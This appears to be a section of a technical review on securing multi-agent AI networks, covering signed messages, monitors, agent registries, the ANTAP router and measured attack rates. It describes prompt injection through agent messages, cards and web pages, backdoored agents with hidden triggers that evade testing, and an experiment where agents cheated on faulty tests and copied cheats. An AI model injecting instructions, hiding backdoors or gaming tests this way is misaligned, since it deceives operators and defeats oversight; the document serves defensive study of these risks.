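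*Signed messages* carry a digital signature that the sending agent makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Each message also has a provenance record listing the agent it came from, the task that produced it and all earlier contributors. The receiving agent checks the signature first and quarantines any message without a valid one. A document that imitates a message from the orchestrator fails this check because its author doesn't have the orchestrator's key.

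A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show that the message is safe. If the translator has already obeyed a hidden instruction, it will sign the tainted translation with its own valid key. Signing alone reduced the success rate of attacks through agent messages to 2.8%, which is surprising given this limit, and a network whose agents are themselves misled may see less benefit. The provenance record could help in such cases if the receiver uses it to treat anything derived from an outside document with caution.

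*Sanitising* checks that every message entering or leaving an agent has the expected structure, uses a small classifier to distinguish data from instructions, and limits the message's length so that it can't push the receiver's own instructions out of its context. It was the best single defence against instructions in tool outputs, but it made no difference to attacks through agent messages, even though it inspects those too.

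The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that is the rate per message and the errors are independent, a workflow with 15 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator would need an easy way to resolve false alarms, such as asking the sending agent to rephrase.

*Scoped privileges* give each agent access only to the tools for its role. For example, the retrieval agent can search documents but can't run code. The system's gateway enforces the limits, so no text an agent reads can override them. In the tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Scoped privileges don't stop an agent from misusing a tool it does have, such as a payment agent paying the wrong account.

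*Anomaly detection* starts from a map of which agents normally send messages to which others. A separate monitor, which can read messages but not change them, raises an alarm when a message goes to an unexpected recipient, when an agent sends an unusual number of messages, or when the content or the order of steps looks wrong. The monitor caught 84% of the attacks on the orchestrator. The map is easy to draw for six agents with fixed roles, but it would be harder to maintain where a router chooses partners by similarity and new agents keep arriving, because agents would routinely message new recipients.

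Together the checks added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow with 15 messages. In the simplified model, they lower the chance that a recipient becomes affected. If 31% of recipients passed an instruction on, R would exceed 1 once each affected agent reached more than three others. At 1.2%, each would have to reach more than 83. This is only an illustration, because Paul and Nandy measured agents exceeding their roles, not copying text.

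In this test's baseline, system prompts already told the agents to refuse unauthorised requests, but nearly a third of the injections still succeeded. The warning in the Anthropic and EPFL experiments worked almost perfectly. The most likely reasons for the difference are that Paul and Nandy's injections didn't have to include instructions to copy them, and that the models they tested date from 2024. Paul and Nandy also fixed their attacks in advance, after refining them against the system prompts but not against the four defences, and they expect adaptive attackers to do better.

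### Detectors that compare message embeddings

Some defences use embeddings to find suspicious messages, assuming that harmful messages lie apart from benign ones. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (ICML 2026) found that such detectors fail when the two lie close together.

The paper also proposes using the sending model's confidence. The probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote can reveal a problem even when the embeddings look normal. The system drops messages with suspicious confidence scores or gives them less weight. Doing this made groups of agents more robust across several models and layouts. The signal fades as the agents exchange more rounds of messages, so the check has to come early. It also requires the token probabilities, which an agent run by another company may not provide.

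## Checking agents instead of trusting their descriptions

Instead of relying on an agent's own description, a registry can check who runs the agent, what it can do, and what it is allowed to do. In the invoice example, the company would want to check that the translator belongs to the firm named on its card, translates accurately, and has permission to see financial records. Each check needs its own evidence, because a reputable firm can run a poor translator, and an excellent translator may not be allowed to see the invoices.

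### Who runs the agent

Version 1.0 of A2A lets publishers sign their agent cards. As with the signed messages in "Injected instructions passed from agent to agent", anyone with the publisher's public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the card since it was signed. According to *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent framework AG2, an attacker who altered a card unnoticed could redirect calls to another address, remove a login requirement or list skills the agent doesn't have.

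However, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list the signature as an optional field in an A2A card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the specification advises clients to verify a signature if there is one, and calls the resulting assurance a baseline. An attacker who can replace a card can also delete its signature, so signatures do little to protect a client that accepts unsigned cards.

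A valid signature proves only that the holder of a key approved the card, not that the card is true. The client also has to know whose key it is, since anyone can create a key and claim it belongs to the translation firm.

Registries can settle whose key it is by tying each key to a web domain. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, describe a system with three layers. A root keeps the list of trusted registries, the registries enrol agents, and resolvers copy the registries' records and answer searches. Enrolment works as follows:

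1. The agent's owner creates a pair of keys and sends the registry the public one, along with the agent's name, address and skill descriptions.
2. The registry asks the owner to publish a random value in the domain's public records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. This is domain validation.
3. The registry adds its own name to the agent's. An agent from abc.com that enrols at atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn, so clients can see which registry vouches for it.
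4. The agent receives two certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a name. One is for contact with other organisations and the other for contact within its own.
5. The registry records the enrolment in a transparency log and publishes the agent's card.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't alter without being noticed. If an attacker tricked a registry into issuing a certificate in the translation firm's name, the certificate would appear in the log, where the firm could find it. Clients can choose among three levels of verification. The basic level checks the two certificates, the next also checks the log, and the highest also compares the certificate's key with a signed record in the domain name system.

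*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an IETF Internet-Draft, combines the same elements. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes a registry that works this way, so domain validation for agents is already more than a proposal.

In the prototype by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, enrolment took 58 milliseconds on average and a search took 25. The system handled more than 19,000 enrolments per second. It can be this fast because it doesn't test whether an agent can do what its card claims. Zhang, Yao and colleagues state that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe outputs or misuse tools, and they recommend monitoring its behaviour as well.

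Domain validation stops an attacker from enrolling under the translation firm's domain, but not from buying a domain with a similar name. Some certificates also verify the organisation behind a domain, but according to the ANS draft, agents rarely use them. If every domain counts as a separate publisher, an attacker could also get around the per-publisher limit tested in *ToolFlood* by buying more domains.

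Temporary agents may have no domain. For these, *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol, uses the public key as the agent's name. A client can then be sure it is still dealing with the same key holder, but a new key has no history, and an agent with a bad reputation can create another key.

### What the agent may do

An agent with a verified identity can still register a misleading vector. Yan and colleagues call this capability poisoning and give the example of a logging agent whose vector matches requests for financial audits, so that it receives sensitive work. In their remedy, a trusted body called a domain authority issues a signed credential that ties the agent's key to its permitted field of work. When the agent registers, the gateway checks the credential's signature and then whether the vector falls within that field. If either check fails, the gateway must reject the registration.

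The gateway also records every change to its routing table in a tamper-evident log and signs each routing decision. The signature covers the chosen agent's identity, its address and the time, so nobody can substitute another agent as the decision travels back to the requester. All of this is still a proposal, an individual submission to the IETF by five researchers.

The draft requires the field check but doesn't define how to perform it. A simple method would be to require a minimum cosine similarity with a reference vector for the field. Suppose the reference for translation is (0.8, 0.6) and the minimum is 0.95. An agent authorised only to translate couldn't register the accountant's vector (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0.60. But it could register (0.75, 0.66), the central vector that outranked the translator in "Vectors that are close to many requests", because its similarity is above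 0.99.

With hundreds of dimensions, a vector at the centre of the whole collection would usually lie further from any one field, so the check should reject it more often. A vector at the centre of the authorised field would still pass, and an agent with that vector could attract a large share of translation requests even if it translated badly.

### Descriptions and scores from someone else

A registry can also get information about an agent's skills from someone other than the agent's owner. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example of a third-party credential, in which an evaluator signs a statement that an agent scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a general test of agents. The statement also gives scores for separate skills, such as 0.82 for planning and 0.68 for operating a computer, and links to the full report.

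An agent can't raise its signed evaluation scores without invalidating the signature. How useful the scores are still depends on who the evaluator is and how closely the test resembles the work. For example, an agent with a good planning score may be unable to translate an invoice.

In *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools, the company that deploys the tools has its own language model write the descriptions, then signs them. The registry computes embeddings from the signed text, so a publisher can't tune the wording to rank highly. If an intruder tampers with the index, the company can rebuild it from the signed cards. This design should help against the tuned descriptions in earlier sections, but if the company's model relies on the publisher's documentation, it may restate false claims from it.

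### How ANTAP scores agents

The most direct way to check an agent is to give it work and see how well it does. *Linguistic Firewall*, an ICML workshop paper by Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), presents a router built on this principle. The router, ANTAP (Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker), never reads an agent's description.

Before an agent can receive work, it takes a set of test questions with known answers. It gets +1 for a question if it answers correctly and uses no tool without authorisation. Otherwise it gets −1. ANTAP then looks for a pattern that links the embeddings of the questions to the results:

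W* = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q

Suppose there are K agents and N questions, and each embedding has d numbers.

- Q is a table with N rows and d columns, in which each row is the embedding of one question. Qᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
- Y is a table of the results, with a row for each agent and a column for each question. Every entry is +1 or −1.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
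- λ is a positive number that keeps the weights small, so that a few odd results don't distort the pattern. Alsheich and colleagues set it to 1.
- The raised −1 stands for the matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing by the matrix in brackets.
- W* is the outcome, with a row of d weights for each agent.

This is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a straight-line relationship while penalising large weights. When a request arrives, the router computes its embedding z and multiplies:

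s = W*z

The list s contains one score per agent, and the request goes to the agent with the highest score. Writing the formula out in full shows what the score measures:

s = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Qz)

Qz contains the dot product of the request with each test question, which measures how similar the two are. The middle part of the formula corrects for test questions that resemble one another. An agent therefore scores well if it passed the questions most like the request.

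Suppose the weather agent has again copied the translator's card, so a similarity router can't tell them apart. ANTAP has given each agent two test questions, one on translation with the embedding (1, 0) and one on weather with the embedding (0, 1). These are new vectors, chosen for easy arithmetic. With λ = 1, the matrix in brackets is twice the identity matrix, so each agent's weights are half its test results. The request is "Put this weather forecast into French", with the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

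| Agent | Translation test | Weather test | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | +1 | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 |
| Weather agent | −1 | +1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1 |

The translator wins. Rewriting the weather agent's card, even with false claims or hidden instructions, would leave its score at −0.1 because the calculation doesn't use the card. The score would change only if the agent produced different test results.

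The part of the formula after Y depends only on the questions, so the registry computes it once. To add an agent that has taken the tests, the registry multiplies the agent's results by that part.

### Attacks through the description

Alsheich and colleagues compared ANTAP with two other routers, AutoGen and EmbedLLM. AutoGen is a framework in which a language model reads the agents' descriptions and picks an agent. EmbedLLM scores agents with learned embeddings. The researchers built their own version of EmbedLLM and fitted it on the same test questions as ANTAP. The pool normally had four honest agents and one malicious one.

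| Test | What counted as a success for the attacker | ANTAP | EmbedLLM | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the description, MMLU | Malicious agent received the question | 0.2% | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| Instructions in the description, Big-Bench Hard | Malicious agent received the question | 0.4% | 0.9% | 67.3% |
| Hidden trigger, MMLU | Malicious agent received a question containing the trigger | 0.3–2.4% | 12–21% | 73–79% |
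| Harmful requests, AgentHarm | An agent that complied received the request | 54.55% | 64.20% | 67.61% |

In the description tests, the malicious agent's card contained an instruction to choose that agent. ANTAP's rate was slightly above zero because its scores are estimates, and the malicious agent occasionally had the highest one. EmbedLLM also did far better than AutoGen, so most of ANTAP's improvement over AutoGen doesn't depend on its particular formula. Both ANTAP and EmbedLLM choose an agent without having a language model read the cards.

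The malicious agent was also a mock-up that the researchers had marked as failing every test question. This isolates the effect of the description, but it means the 0.2% applies to an agent with no ability. A real attacker could build a malicious agent on a good language model, and ANTAP would then send it work because it would score well on the tests.

ANTAP's scoring can favour a malicious agent over an honest one, because it counts an unauthorised tool call the same as a wrong answer. Suppose an honest agent answers 80% of the questions correctly, and a malicious one answers all of them correctly but leaks data in 5% of cases. The honest agent's average score is 0.6 and the malicious agent's is 0.9. If the leaks are spread evenly over all subjects, ANTAP will prefer the malicious agent. A registry would probably do better to exclude any agent that misuses a tool, whatever its other results.

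AutoGen's 75.3% is uncertain too. In separate tests that varied one feature of the system at a time, AutoGen's rate in the default setup was only 24.69%, against 1.26% for ANTAP. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two AutoGen figures add up to almost 100%, which suggests a mix-up, but each is consistent with the accuracy reported beside it. The tests also used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as AutoGen's router, far smaller than the models many developers would use.

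ANTAP answered 65.1% of the MMLU questions correctly in the description test, compared with 46.3% for EmbedLLM and 12.3% for AutoGen. These tests are good evidence that ANTAP avoids bad agents, but weak evidence that it matches tasks to specialists. The paper reports that the strongest honest agent answered about 71% correctly by itself, so a router that sent everything to that agent might have matched ANTAP's accuracy, and it would never have sent the malicious agent a question. The comparison isn't exact, because the 71% covers only questions without a trigger.

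### Agents with hidden triggers

A backdoored agent behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in a request. The researchers built one from an older Llama model trained on poisoned data and gave it an honest-looking description. They tried five versions with different triggers. ANTAP sent the backdoored agent at most 2.4% of the questions that contained the trigger.

However, half of the test questions used to set up ANTAP already contained the triggers, so the agent misbehaved during testing and received −1. A registry normally wouldn't know the trigger phrases, so Alsheich and colleagues repeated the test using only questions without them. The rates were still low, between 0.6% and 4.6%.

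They describe this as a second line of defence, but they also give a simpler explanation, that ANTAP avoided the backdoored model because the model was weak. It answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, where random guessing between four options would get 25%, and ANTAP would avoid an honest agent with such poor results too. Neither version of the test covers the most worrying case, a capable agent with a trigger that the registry doesn't know. Such an agent would pass the tests, and nothing in its score would reveal the backdoor.

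### Harmful requests and altered requests

In the AgentHarm test, every agent was honest and the requests were harmful. The router was supposed to send each request to an agent that would refuse it. An attack succeeded when the request reached an agent that complied, so these rates measure something different from the 0.2% in the description test.

The paper gives different results in its table (54.55% for ANTAP, 64.20% for EmbedLLM and 67.61% for AutoGen) and its text (64.77%, 69.89% and 94.32%). All six figures correspond to whole numbers of the 176 requests, so the two sets may come from different runs. Lower is better, and ANTAP did best in both sets, but its lead over AutoGen is 13 percentage points in the table and 30 in the text.

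The researchers then let an attacker who knew how the router worked add up to 16 tokens to each request. ANTAP's rate stayed between 55% and 63%, while EmbedLLM's rose from 64.20% to about 70% with one added token and to above 86% with three. ANTAP was harder to manipulate, but more than half of the harmful requests reached a compliant agent even without added tokens, so a network couldn't rely on the router to stop them.

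Part of that high rate may come from how the study measured it. ANTAP had only 32 harmful requests to learn from, compared with 1,000 questions in the MMLU tests. The software also counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of 15 fixed phrases, so it would have counted a differently worded refusal or a confused reply as compliance.

None of this shows how easily an attacker could steer an ordinary request to one chosen agent. In principle, the attacks in "Crafted requests that match the wrong entry or model" apply to ANTAP too, because its protection covers only the text in descriptions.

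### Agents that change after the test

ANTAP's guarantees depend on trustworthy tests, and Alsheich and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the questions or the testing environment. However, an attacker may not need to tamper with either, because MMLU is public and an agent could look up the answers. A registry would need secret questions that resemble ordinary requests, and it would have to keep writing new ones because asking a question reveals it to the agent's owner.

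An agent can also pass a test honestly and change later. The ANS draft requires a new version number and certificate for every change to an agent's software, and both are recorded in the ANS log. A registry could attach test results to a version and withdraw them when the version changes. But the log shows only which version the owner declared. As the draft points out, a supplier could pass an audit and then quietly update its model while the certificate stayed valid.

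*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that verifies agents' capabilities and stores the proof on a blockchain. The registry relies partly on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running. This could reveal a change to the agent's own code, but it might miss a change in a language model that the code calls over the internet, and many agents work that way.

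Repeated hidden tests would catch some changes without access to the code. If an agent misbehaves on a share f of all tasks, and n hidden tests are a random sample of those tasks, the chance of catching it at least once is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an agent misbehaves on 1% of tasks, the chance of observing the misbehavior at least once is 63% with 100 hidden tests and 95% with 300. The chance is zero with any number of tests if the agent misbehaves only in response to a phrase that never appears in them.

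### The cost of testing and the barrier to newcomers

ANTAP took only about 27 milliseconds to choose an agent, compared with 428 for AutoGen, but testing the agents beforehand is expensive. Each agent in the MMLU experiments answered 1,000 questions during setup. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, that is $10 per agent, or $100,000 for a registry of 10,000 agents. The registry would have to pay again after every update. Multiple-choice questions are also about the cheapest kind of test. Testing an agent that books travel or edits software would require a realistic environment and a reliable way to grade the outcome.

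Testing agents with fewer questions would take fewer resources but reduce accuracy somewhat. In one comparison, ANTAP's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 test questions and 70.3% with all 1,000. The malicious agent received at most 2.1% of the questions containing the trigger, regardless of how many test questions were used, so a short test may be enough to keep out very weak agents, even if it can't rank the good ones precisely.

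Someone also has to pay for the tests. If the registry pays, an attacker can run up its costs by enrolling thousands of worthless agents. If the agents' owners pay, fake enrolments become expensive, but so does entry for a student or a small firm. Either way, an agent without test results has no row in Y and can't receive work, whereas a router that reads descriptions can use a new agent immediately.

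The barrier is higher for unusual specialists. Suppose an agent translates medieval land deeds, and no test question resembles that task. If the embedding of a translation request is at right angles to those of all the test questions, every entry of Qz is zero, so every agent scores zero and the specialist ranks no higher than the weather agent. Real embeddings are seldom exactly at right angles, but the scores would still depend mostly on results from unrelated subjects. The specialist could supply suitable questions, but an attacker could also supply questions that only its own agent can answer.

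A registry could reserve a small share of low-risk requests for new agents and compare their answers with those of established ones. This would let new agents get started and would test them on real work. However, a patient attacker could also use these requests to build a good record with little effort and misuse it later.

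## How the results hold as networks grow

ANTAP's main tests used five agents, ToolHijacker's used up to 9,650 competing tools, and the Black-Hole attack's used up to 8.8 million stored vectors. A test on millions of documents shows whether a search finds a malicious text among many others, but not what a large group of agents would do with it. Tests on a few live agents do show how those agents respond to the text, but it competes with few others.

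### How large and realistic the tests were

| Test | Agents or entries | Malicious agents or entries | Final selector | Tasks carried out | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agent card (He and colleagues) | 528 entries | 1 | No | No | No defence tested |
| ToolHijacker | 199 or 9,650 honest tools | 1 per task | Yes | No | No |
| Forged profiles (Mu) | 20 clients | 1 or 3 | No | In some tests | Yes, against one filter |
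| Black-Hole attack | Up to 8.8 million vectors | About 1% of vectors | No | No | No |
| Poisoned documents (Chang and colleagues) | 26,000 to 8.8 million documents | 1 per question | No | Only with one mailbox | Yes |
| ANTAP | 5 agents | 1 | No | Yes | Only through requests |
| Checks between agents (Paul and Nandy) | 6 agents | 50 texts on each of 14 routes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-spreading ideas (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | 6 agents | 1 | No | Yes | Yes, on one model |

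No test in the table combined a large registry with a final selector and agents that carried out the tasks. Multiplying rates from separate tests doesn't reliably give the combined rate. Suppose one test finds that a search returns a malicious entry for 60% of requests, and another test, which skips the search, finds that agents obey the entry for 50% of the same requests. The combined rate could be between 10% and 50%, depending on how much the two groups of requests overlap.

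*Surviving the Router* (2026) is better designed for this purpose. An attack on a task counts as successful only if the router returns the malicious skill among its top k and the agent then runs the harmful part. The agent should still solve the user's task, because people are unlikely to keep using a skill that doesn't do what it advertises.

### More entries and approximate search

Suppose n honest agents and m malicious ones match a request equally well. The chance that a malicious agent ranks first is then

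m / (m + n)

If one translator is malicious and 19 are honest, 5% of translators are malicious. With 199 honest translators the share falls to 0.5%, but with ten malicious translators and 190 honest ones it is 5% again. Adding weather agents to the network doesn't change this share. Growth therefore protects users only if honest agents in the specialty they need multiply faster than malicious ones.

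The measurements show no consistent rise or fall in risk as networks grow. Chang and colleagues saw no visible effect of store size, although good legitimate documents made their attack harder. ToolHijacker succeeded less often with GPT-4o among 9,650 tools (85%) than among 199 (96%), but the two collections differ in more than size. The study by He and colleagues used a single pool of 528, so it can't show a trend. Attacks that need a fixed share of the collection, such as the Black-Hole attack, require more malicious entries as it grows.

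Large registries also need approximate search. None of the tests in the table compared it with exact search under attack, so there is no evidence on whether it raises or lowers the risk. An index that skips most vectors could miss a malicious entry or the honest entry that would have ranked above it. A hub might be easier to find than an ordinary entry because many other vectors link to it.

Spreading an index over many machines can also leave some of them with outdated copies. In Giusti and colleagues' design, agents share updates by gossip, periodically exchanging only the differences between their local sets of profiles. If an operator withdraws a malicious profile, an agent that hasn't yet received the update could keep using it.

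Qin and colleagues' decentralised scheme has the same weakness, though it numbers each agent's updates so that others can tell which is newest. It also limits how far a false advertisement travels. With the default of two hops and four neighbours per agent, an advertisement reaches at most 4 + 12 = 16 other agents, so one attacker's reach should not grow with the network, provided that honest agents enforce the limit. The simulations had no attackers, so this protection remains untested.

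### Several registries

When there are several registries, an attacker can look for the one with the weakest checks. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the scanners that public skill registries use. ClawHub runs three scanners, while SkillsMP runs none, though it indexes more than four million skill files.

If each of ten registries independently has a 5% chance of admitting a particular malicious entry, the chance that at least one admits it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An agent that searches all ten and merges the results would be exposed to any one registry's mistake. This is only a calculation, and although the survey of scanners shows that checks are uneven, it does not show that agents searching several registries choose malicious entries more often.

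### Longer delegation chains

In a longer chain, an injected instruction that has to survive every handover is less likely to reach the end, but a false card has more chances to be chosen and needs only one. If each routing decision has an independent 2% chance of choosing a malicious agent, about 18% of chains with ten decisions will choose one at least once. None of the tests in the table compared chains of different lengths, so there is no direct evidence that attacks succeed more or less often as chains grow.

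Long chains make it harder to check who authorised a task. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A establishes identity only between an agent and its immediate caller. If the translator passes the invoice to a subcontractor, the subcontractor can check that the translator sent it, but not whether the company agreed to share it. Existing web standards can address this by carrying a signed record of each delegation and restricting a credential to one recipient, so that an agent in the middle can't reuse it elsewhere. The agent protocols treat these protections as optional, so an agent can't assume that the others use them.

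Having several agents do the same task and vote on the answer may help less than expected. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) considers open networks in which delegation has no fixed limit and agents share training data and prompts, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they always fail together.

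### Flooding a registry

An attacker can also send a registry so many entries or searches that it stops serving honest agents. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three protocols on 14 weaknesses, including this one. The protocols are A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), and CORAL, which combines a central server with blockchain payments.

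They judged ACP the most exposed to flooding. Its agents find one another through central registries, and rate limits on submissions are optional, so an attacker could register thousands of invalid profiles. They judged A2A largely unaffected, because it has no central registry to flood.

Both judgements come from the literature, not from a test. The only live flooding test was on CORAL, where the attacking program opened 20 sessions and 20 connections in each of 50 trials without reaching a limit. Louck and colleagues call this resource exhaustion, but it shows only that the server set no limit below 20. The test also opened sessions on a server instead of filling a directory with false agents, so it doesn't show how a flooded agent registry would behave.

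A2A resisted floods but scored worse overall than ACP and CORAL. The researchers gave one point for each confirmed weakness and half a point for each partial one, for totals of 12 for A2A, 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL. The comparison is also dated because, according to Lotfi and colleagues, A2A has since absorbed ACP. A2A clients can also get cards from registries, and flooding a registry harms the clients that depend on it.

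An attacker with many accounts can get around rate limits, the obvious defence. Another option is proof of work, in which the sender's computer must solve a small puzzle before each submission. If the puzzle takes ten seconds, an honest developer would hardly notice, while 10,000 false entries would take one computer 28 hours. An attacker with 100 computers would need only 17 minutes, so proof of work can slow a flood of false entries but not prevent it.

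### Why most alarms are false

A detector that works well in a small test can be hard to use in a large registry. Suppose a registry has 100,000 entries, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious entries and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 9 malicious entries and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

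where b is the share of entries that are malicious, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless entries it wrongly flags.

The total number of entries doesn't appear in the formula, so growth alone doesn't make the flags less reliable, but it does add review work. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the 1,009 flagged entries would take 84 hours. Reviewing the flags in a registry ten times as large, with the same share of malicious entries, would take 840 hours.

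The next table applies the formula to detectors whose rates have been measured. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured the first row directly, counting both suspicious and malicious cards as targets. The other rows apply measured rates to larger collections.

| Detector | Collection | Malicious entries flagged | Harmless entries flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge of agent cards | 310 cards, 28 of them targets | 25 | 14 | 64% |
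| The same judge | 100,000 entries, 10 malicious | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Best skill detector | 98,380 skills, 157 malicious | 146 | 6,200 | 2.3% |
| Best skill detector in use at a registry | 98,380 skills, 157 malicious | 149 | 17,500 | 0.8% |

The judge's accuracy is the same in the first two rows. Only the share of targets differs. Targets make up 9% of the real cards and 0.01% of the imagined registry.

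The figure of 157 malicious skills among 98,380 comes from a survey of public registries that Yang, Ying and colleagues cite. When they checked the 157 by hand, they confirmed only 95 as malicious, which would lower the third row's 2.3% to 1.4%. They also measured the false alarm rates on just 591 benign skills, mostly from constructed test sets, so the rates on real skills may be quite different. One scanner that ClawHub uses advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had checked, or nearly 39,000, which gives users little reason to heed its warnings.

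Many false alarms occurred because the detectors flagged sensitive operations, such as reading a password, without considering whether the skill needed them for its stated purpose. Yang, Ying and colleagues revised one detector's instructions to address such errors, and its average accuracy score improved in eight of nine settings.

Requiring two detectors to flag an entry would help a great deal if their errors were independent. In the 100,000-entry example, the two would jointly flag about 8 malicious entries and 10 harmless ones, so 45% of the flags would be right. But two detectors that both treat any skill that reads a password as suspicious will make many of the same mistakes. A registry could also start its reviews with the flagged entries that searches return most often, since an entry that never reaches the top-k can't receive work.

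### Cheating among 256 agents

As a network grows, its agents can write to more places, such as shared records, memories and code repositories, and each place can carry one agent's behaviour to others. In the simplified model of spread, this raises the number of new agents each affected agent reaches. There is some evidence that risk rises in this way.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which studied whether agents copy cheating. The agents wrote code for a problem with one wrong visible test, so correct code would fail it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

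Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The other 191 were live agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. In every round, an agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

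The gap between the cheating rates of agents with a cheating neighbour (44%) and those without one (2%) may overstate the influence of neighbours. All 3,055 agents on the second problem followed the rule, so if the 2% includes them, the rate for agents without a cheating neighbour on the first problem was higher. Some agents certainly cheated without a cheating neighbour, because about 21 agents per network (11%) cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours.

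Smaller tests in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw provide stronger evidence that agents copy one another. Adding one cheat labelled "accepted" to a shared record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, so a network's risk depends heavily on which models it runs.

Size alone seemed to matter little. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. All the networks had 256 agents and six neighbours per agent, so the results don't show whether a network of 10,000 agents would do worse.

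Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 20% copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent further cheating either. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Hiding rejected work might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

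None of this was a routing attack. The code travelled along fixed links, so no router chose who saw it, and the planted cheater gave no instructions to anyone. If an embedding search had chosen which earlier work each agent saw, a cheat might have reached agents with similar tasks far beyond the cheater's six neighbours, or it might have ranked below better matches and not been shown.

### Attacks on deployed systems

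Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found about one valid agent card per 116,000 domains, so there is not yet much of an open A2A network to attack. Their scan checked the standard address on each domain and would have missed cards held only in a company's registry.

Attackers have been much more active in skill registries. In February 2026, researchers uncovered ClawHavoc, a campaign that distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, the skill registry for the agent program OpenClaw. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a secure agent protocol, puts the number at more than 824. It also cites a count of over 30,000 copies of OpenClaw that anyone could reach over the internet.

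Most malicious skills seem to work by getting someone to install software. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from public sources, and 86.3% of them offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake component first. Only 12 were designed to change an agent's goals or instructions. One skill's files included directions to collect other agents' system prompts and spread to those agents, but this doesn't show that it spread.

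Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. The raw count therefore overstates the variety of attacks, but every copy is another entry that a search could return.

An entry can also turn malicious after people have come to trust it. Lotfi and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, an email-sending software package that behaved correctly for 15 releases. A single added line then copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

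Web prompt injection is a separate problem because the malicious text is on a web page that an agent reads, rather than in a registry entry or a message between agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two real campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a fake documentation page contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, a copy of a cryptocurrency service's website contained instructions for agents to treat the copy as authoritative and rank it first.

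Zscaler tested the pages on 26 models in a sandbox, and four made the payment. Two models classified the fake service as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison. The request to be ranked first resembles the malicious agent card in the A2A survey, but these pages reached agents through web search engines, which the attackers had manipulated separately.

None of these cases shows an attacker diverting a task between deployed agents by manipulating embeddings. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, because a malicious translation agent might translate an invoice well and keep a copy. Lotfi and colleagues note that current monitoring frameworks don't record model routers' decisions. If agent routers' decisions also go unrecorded, an operator who suspected a diversion would have no record of which agents the router had considered or how they had scored.
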